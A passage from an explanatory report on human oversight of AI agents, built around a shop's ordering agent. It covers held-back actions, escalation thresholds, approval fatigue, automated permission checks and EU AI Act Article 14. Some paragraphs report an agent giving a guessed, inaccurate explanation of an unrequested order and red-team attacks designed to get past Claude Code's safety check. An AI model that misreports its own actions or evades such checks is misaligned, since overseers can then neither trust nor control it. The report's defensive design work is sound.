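| Atomix, with the emails put in the wrong class | 300 |

Two other methods that held emails back also sent no incorrect ones, so the delay matters more than the particular software. All of them sent the 500 correct emails. The last row shows how much the result depends on someone classifying each tool correctly.

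In a separate test with GPT-4.1, each tool call in a set of retail tasks had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix finished 57% of the tasks without leaving errors behind, and restarting from a saved state did about as well, at 53%. The other methods, including sagas, managed at most 7%. Faults in a real business should be much rarer.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back changes to local files as well. The agent works on a copy, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox. At the end, the software checks the task as a whole, because steps that are harmless individually can be harmful together. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a password, summarise it and then post the summary to colleagues.

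The researchers wrote 45 such tasks. Cordon stopped the harmful action in all of them, while methods that checked single steps or only outgoing text stopped it in 14. Sending every risky task to an approver raised the average time per task from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, though a shop owner would take far longer to answer.

The main drawback of holding back is that the shop's staff get less notice. If the carrier confirms only on Thursday evening, the staff hear about Saturday's delivery two days ahead instead of four. The agent could send an early email saying that a delivery is likely, but people may act on that too.

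The agent can't hold back an action if it needs the result for the next step. The carrier needs an order number, so the order has to go out before the booking. Some suppliers solve this by reserving goods for an hour, and the reservation lapses unless the buyer confirms. The shop could book the carrier during that hour and then confirm the order.

When two irreversible actions are waiting, the second may fail after the first has gone through. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software on the agent's side can't prevent this unless both receiving services support a joint commitment. The harness can still reduce the risk by first sending the action more likely to fail. A held action can also become outdated while it waits, so it needs a commit guard at the moment of release.

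### The price of noticing late

Most compensating actions have a deadline. For example, an agent orders 200 cases instead of 200 units on Tuesday afternoon, and the bill is $12,000. In this example, refusing the delivery costs the shop $200, returning the goods costs 15% of the price ($1,800), and the product keeps for two weeks.

| When someone notices | What the shop can do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
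| Before the order goes out | Delete it | Nothing |
| Tuesday, before 17:00 | Cancel it | Nothing |
| Thursday | Refuse the delivery | $200 |
| Saturday, after delivery | Keep 17 cases and return 183 | $1,647 |
| Two weeks after delivery | Throw away about 2,120 units | $10,600 |

Refusing the delivery also leaves the shop with no stock on order. If it places a new order on Thursday, it has 57 units to cover four days and misses about 23 sales.

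A check is therefore more useful just before a deadline than just after it. The evening comparison with the supplier's order list catches a wrong order within hours, but by then the supplier has packed it. Running the same comparison at 16:30 would leave half an hour to cancel for free before the 17:00 deadline. For orders placed after 17:00, the deadline is the next day's packing time.

### When the old state is no longer right

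For files on its own computer, an agent can often restore the earlier state exactly. In 15 trials, Cordon discarded a failed agent's changes in about 4 milliseconds, and the interrupted work could continue each time. The usual restore command in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, typically left 73 differences from the earlier state, because it ignores files that Git isn't tracking.

Stock records are harder to correct, because sales and other events keep changing them. Suppose the agent books in a delivery of 200 units that never arrived, which raises the record from 97 to 297. Two days later the record shows 257, because customers have bought 40. Restoring the old figure of 97 would erase those sales from the count and create 40 units of phantom stock. The right correction is to subtract 200, which gives 57.

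Restoring a backup of the whole agent is even riskier. If the owner restores Monday's version to undo a bad update, Tuesday's entry "200 on order" disappears and the agent may order again. A login the owner withdrew on Wednesday may also start working again. Zhang's software prevents the login problem by checking restored permissions against current ones, so that later withdrawals still apply. The shop should also rebuild its list of open orders from the supplier's records before it lets a restored agent buy anything.

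An earlier version can also contain the original fault, as it did at Knight Capital. Little research addresses such problems. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 publications and found any form of rollback in only 27.

An agent can correctly identify a mistake and still be wrong to undo it. Suppose the shop discovers on Wednesday that it has ordered 200 units twice, but a heatwave has just doubled sales to 40 a day. The 400 units will now last ten days, as 200 did before. If the agent cancels the duplicate because it was a mistake on Tuesday, the shop will run short. The agent should check current sales and stock before canceling, just as it would before placing a new order.

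## When to hand a decision to a person

Software can block an order or flag a mismatch, but it can't always decide what to do next. The owner may be the only one who knows whether the shop still needs the product, or how much fits in the storeroom. Escalation means passing such a decision to a person, with the information needed to make it. This takes someone's time and delays the action, so the designer has to choose which decisions are worth escalating.

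### A rule for escalating

Escalation is worthwhile when

c × p × L > K

c is the chance that the reviewer catches an error, p is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, L is the loss that nobody can undo afterwards, and K is the cost of review and delay. The left side is the average loss that a review prevents.

Suppose the shop's owner catches 80% of the wrong orders they review. Each wrong order that goes through loses the shop $400, such as 80 spoiled units at $5 each, and each review costs $10 in time and delay. The owner should then review an order if its chance of being wrong exceeds 10 / (0.8 × 400), or about 3%.

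The threshold depends heavily on L. If the owner will see an order in time to cancel it for free, L is close to zero and a notice is enough. For the 200 cases that spoiled before anyone noticed, L was $10,600, so the threshold is about 0.1%.

The threshold also depends on how many wrong orders the reviewer catches. An owner who catches only one in ten should review only orders with at least a 25% chance of being wrong. The rule doesn't account for good orders that the owner rejects by mistake. If the owner rejects 2% of good orders and each mistake costs $100, the original threshold rises from 3.1% to 3.7%.

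Current agents can have error rates far above these thresholds. Visa tested AI shopping agents on tasks such as buying a TV, and they failed nearly half the time (Roberts 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). If half the shop's orders were wrong, each $10 review would save $160 on average. Repeating a familiar order should be easier than choosing a TV, and some failed purchases cost nothing, but the owner can't assume an error rate below 3%.

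### Why the agent's own estimate is not enough

The harness could use the agent's estimate of p. Suppose the agent estimates 1% when the true figure is 10%. The harness calculates that a review would save $3.20 on average, when it would save $32, and skips the review because it costs more than $3.20. Over 36 orders a year, skipping the reviews costs the shop about $790 more than it saves.

In the ShiftGuard tests, the models' stated confidence was close to chance at distinguishing safe actions from unsafe ones. An agent can also report high confidence after a silent error, because nothing in the result reveals the mistake. For example, it might misname a filter and still get a plausible number of open orders.

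Some evidence suggests that models recognise difficult work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Only 11% of its stops were requests for approval before acting, while 35% offered the user a choice between approaches.

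Designers therefore often rely on fixed rules that ordinary software can check. The shop might use these:

| Basis | The harness escalates when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The supplier is new, or a catalogue field has changed that the owner hasn't marked as harmless | The agent's past results say little about the new situation |
| Size | The order exceeds $1,200 or two weeks' sales | A larger mistake costs more, and the product keeps for only two weeks |
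| Reversibility | Nobody will have a chance to cancel before the deadline | A later check can't recover the loss |

AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone and medium-risk actions with the operator's knowledge, but it waits for approval before taking high-risk or irreversible ones. AWS recommends enforcing these rules at the gateway between the agent and its tools, so that they don't depend on the model following instructions.

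Fixed rules miss actions that look ordinary but are based on outdated facts. When demand has fallen to 8 units a day, an order for 200 from the usual supplier still looks normal and costs the usual $1,000. The shop can cover this case by treating an alarm about changed demand as novelty. The next order then goes to the owner, who can find the cause and correct the reorder point.

### What the message contains

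AWS recommends that a request for review contain the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of what the agent has done. For the shop, a message about the new pack size might read:

> The supplier now sells this product in cases of 12 instead of single units. We have 97 units, about five days' sales, and none on order. The agent proposes ordering 17 cases (204 units) for $1,020. The last order was 200 units for $1,000. Please reply by 16:30. Without a reply, the agent will order 9 cases (108 units).

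The message gives the quantity in units as well as cases, because "17 cases" alone would be hard to compare with the last order. It should also link to the supplier's catalogue page, because if the agent has misread the pack size, its summary will contain the same mistake and the owner can discover it only from that page.

An agent can sometimes involve its owner without asking for approval. Chase distinguishes review from a question, which the agent asks when it lacks a fact, and from a notification, which flags something important without the agent taking action. If the agent only lacks one fact, such as whether the Christmas market is still on, asking about it is better than proposing an order for 400 units. The owner is more likely to think about the answer, which also applies to later orders.

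### Who receives it and how long it waits

The message should go to someone who knows the missing fact and has the authority to act on it. In a small shop, that is the owner. At a retailer with 500 products, demand alarms should go to a planner who can change the reorder rules. Staff who only approve orders can't do much about these alarms and, with more than one false alarm a day, would soon learn to dismiss them. On the hospital ward, a question about tonight's shift should go to the manager on duty, with a second person to contact if the manager doesn't answer.

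The channel an agent uses to reach people also matters. Chase's company, LangChain, first had its agents message people on Slack, but unanswered messages piled up and people lost track of them. It then built an "agent inbox" that lists every open request. The first version sorted requests only by time, so an urgent one could sit among trivial ones. AWS recommends monitoring the length of the queue, because a growing backlog means reviewers can't keep up.

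The designer can set a time limit by working backwards from the moment when the fallback action would come too late. If an agency needs two hours to send a nurse for a shift that starts at 21:00, the ward has to call it by 19:00. The shop's safety stock of 17 units covers a wait of just under a day, so if the owner usually takes a day to reply, the agent should ask when the stock falls to 118, the reorder point for a five-day wait.

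A reply can also arrive after the time limit. If the agent has already ordered 9 cases and the owner then approves 17, the harness should order only the remaining 8, after checking that the price and pack size haven't changed again.

### What happens if nobody answers

The agent can hold the action, go ahead with it, or carry out a safe default that someone chose in advance. The best choice depends on what happens in the meantime.

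Suppose the shop is selling 40 units a day before Christmas, and the agent has a standing instruction to order 400 at a time. Stock has fallen to 177, the reorder point at that level of sales, when an email suggests that the city may cancel the Christmas market. The agent asks the owner, who doesn't reply for three days. If the market is cancelled, sales return to 20 a day. The table assumes that older stock sells first and that new units keep for two weeks.

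| Until the owner replies | The market goes ahead | The city cancels the market |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: order nothing | 103 sales missed | No loss |
| Proceed: order 400 | No loss | 217 units spoil, costing $1,085 |
| Safe default: order 200 | No loss | 17 units spoil, costing $85 |

The default works well here because the shop can buy more once the owner replies. It is a compromise that limits the harm from either of two possible mistakes.

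A nursing shift can't be split this way. Suppose Ana has called in sick for Monday night, and Elif, the only nurse who could cover without breaking a rest rule, isn't available. At 17:30 the agent asks the ward manager whether to give the shift to Ben and find someone else for his Wednesday shift, or to pay an agency.

| If nobody replies by 19:00 | Monday night | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: leave the shift open | The ward is a nurse short | Possible harm to patients |
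| Proceed: assign Ben | Covered | Someone must replace Ben on Wednesday, or the ward breaks the rest rule |
| Safe default: book an agency nurse | Covered | The ward pays extra |

Waiting for a reply is the worst choice for this shift, because the night will begin anyway. It is the safe default for a request to swap two shifts next month, since the existing roster still works. The ward also has to arrange the agency contract and authorize the agent to spend the money beforehand, because otherwise the agent's default action would itself need approval.

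### Deciding each order or guiding the agent

A person who gets involved can decide each order or give the agent general guidance. Baek and colleagues compared these roles in a classroom experiment with InventoryBench. The 69 participants each played up to three ordering games based on real products, for a total of 187 results. They were randomly assigned a different role in each game. The score is again the share of the highest conceivable profit.

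| Who made the orders | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, with the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Model, with the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Model, with the formula's advice and a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, with advice from the formula and the model | 0.534 |

People did best when they saw the model's recommendation and reasoning but placed each order themselves. The advantage over guiding the model was statistically significant. Guiding the model every four periods didn't improve on letting it work alone.

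The participants contributed the same kind of knowledge as the model. In one game, some orders never arrived, and the model didn't always detect this. Participants then ordered more than it recommended. In a game about a blazer, they ordered less than the model recommended in summer and more as autumn approached.

Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the game, did better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone. An average gain could arise without this if weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it, so they compared the spread of scores to rule that out. The figures are minimums inferred from different groups, because nobody played the same game both with and without the model. The average benefit to individuals was clearly positive in only one of the three games.

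The experiment supports giving people the final decision on difficult orders, but it covered only three products in a voluntary game with no real money at stake, and the score didn't count the participants' time. Baek and colleagues note that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the gap. The experiment also didn't test escalation itself, in which the person sees only a few selected orders.

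Other research found less benefit from people's corrections. Baek and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which teams of people and AI often did no better than the stronger of the two alone. They also cite a 2009 study of forecasts at four supply-chain companies, where small manual changes tended to make forecasts worse and large ones tended to improve them. The shop's owner should probably leave an order for 204 units alone unless there is a reason for a large change.

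### How approval becomes a habit

In November 2026 the investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs that he hadn't asked for. His AI agent had put four cartons of 18 in his grocery cart, and Smith had checked out himself. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent found no note explaining the choice. The agent suggested that it had misread an entry for eggs on Smith's list, but the list didn't include eggs.

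Checking out was a form of approval, but the person who did it missed the mistake. A screen that marked the eggs as "not on your list" might have helped. The harness should also save the agent's reason for each item when the agent chooses it, because an explanation produced afterwards may be a guess.

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a problem with automating most of a job and leaving people to watch for failures. The automation usually works, so these people lose the practice and awareness they need when it doesn't. An owner who hasn't ordered stock by hand for a year may no longer know what a normal order looks like.

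Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system instead of checking for oneself. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) summarises a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues. People using an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to warn them about, while people working without an aid missed 3%. An agent's recommendation can therefore lower the reviewer's chance of catching an error, which is c in the escalation rule.

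Approval fatigue builds up over many requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people on GitHub. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

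The AI-written code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. A later study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found a change in reviewers' behaviour, but not the expected decline in the language of their reviews. Approvals rose steadily rather than suddenly, so a manager might not notice standards slipping in any particular week.

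Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence about missed errors. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. With the shop's figures, a reviewer who caught 5% of errors would be worth using only if the order had at least a 50% chance of being wrong.

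These results apply more to large businesses than to the shop. The shop's owner would approve about 36 orders a year, while a retailer with 500 similar products would approve about 50 a day. The retailer could rotate reviewers and recheck long runs of approvals, as Yu and colleagues suggest. It could also measure c by occasionally inserting a wrong order and checking whether the reviewer rejects it, provided the harness blocks that order from going out.

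Reviewers may pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Some of those rejections were probably matters of taste, but the difference suggests that a manager would examine a plan for the Christmas season more closely than the day's fiftieth order.

### Approval or enforced limits

Supporters of human approval argue that an agent should not act alone when a mistake would be too serious. Willison wants a person to check anything that affects outsiders, and AWS wants approval for irreversible actions. A person can also object for reasons that nobody wrote into the software, such as the size of the storeroom.

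Critics reply that routine approval adds delay and a false sense of safety. Anthropic's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with an automated check that blocks risky actions. In the experiment, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. Requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

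The result is strong evidence against asking people to approve every command, but it comes from the company that sells the product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an order for 200 cases looks much like an order for 200 units.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

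In its earlier study of autonomy, Anthropic found that people change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that people should instead be able to intervene.

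Intervening is harder with a trigger-driven agent. A programmer running Claude Code may be watching the screen, but nobody is watching when the shop's agent starts at six in the evening. To intervene, the owner needs a notice before the supplier's cancellation deadline. Programmers can also test code before using it, while a shop may not learn that an order was wrong until the stock spoils.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems, so the two sides agree on more than the argument suggests. Such reviews needn't be frequent, since only 0.8% of the agent actions in its study appeared irreversible. However, Claude made that classification, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. The evidence favours spending caps and other enforced limits on every order, because they work even when the owner is tired. Approval is most useful for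 the few decisions where the owner has information the software lacks.

### Widening permission in stages

The owner doesn't have to choose one arrangement permanently. The agent can start with little authority and gain more as its results justify it.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose orders | Decides each one |
| 2 | Order up to 200 units from the usual supplier | Gets a notice in time to cancel |
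| 3 | Change the order size within set limits | Handles exceptions and checks a sample |

The second stage resembles what *Agentic Autonomy Levels* calls scoped task delegation. The agent gets a task with a clear goal, constraints and a definition of success, while a person stays near enough to interrupt.

Moving the agent up a stage based on measured performance takes more data than a small shop has. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 3.1% threshold, the owner needs about 95 orders in a row without an error. At 36 orders a year, this takes more than two and a half years. One error raises the requirement to about 150 orders. The owner can speed this up by running the agent on records of past orders and comparing its choices with what the shop actually needed.

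A retailer with 500 products would collect 95 orders in two days, but they would be much weaker evidence than 95 independent orders because they would share the same weather and supplier conditions. The trial should last long enough to include a holiday, a late delivery and a change in demand.

If the owner switches to a new model or supplier, the agent should go back a stage to narrower permissions, because the old results may no longer apply. Similarly, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total within a session.

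Anthropic introduced auto mode in stages, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It began in March 2026 as a preview for customers on one business plan, became available to everyone on July 10, and became the default for several plans in August after further tests. In one test, the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past the check. Anthropic then gave the check more information about its surroundings, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

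### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make human oversight compulsory only for agents that it classes as high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules take effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I.

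The rules probably would not cover the shop's agent. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists uses such as exam scoring, credit scoring and managing workers, but not stock ordering. The 2026 regulation clarifies that software used only for convenience, automation or efficiency doesn't count as a safety component. An agent that assigns nurses to shifts is more likely to be covered because it manages workers, though this depends on the wording of Annex III.

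BAUER GROUP's *Human Oversight*, a company's compliance guide, lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do:

- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it.
- Stay aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system.
- Stop the system safely.

None of these items requires a person to approve each action. A hospital could let an agent fill shifts by itself if a manager understood its limits, could reverse its assignments and could stop it. The manager would also need timely notices, because a bad assignment can't be reversed once the shift has begun. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and most still approved the dangerous command.
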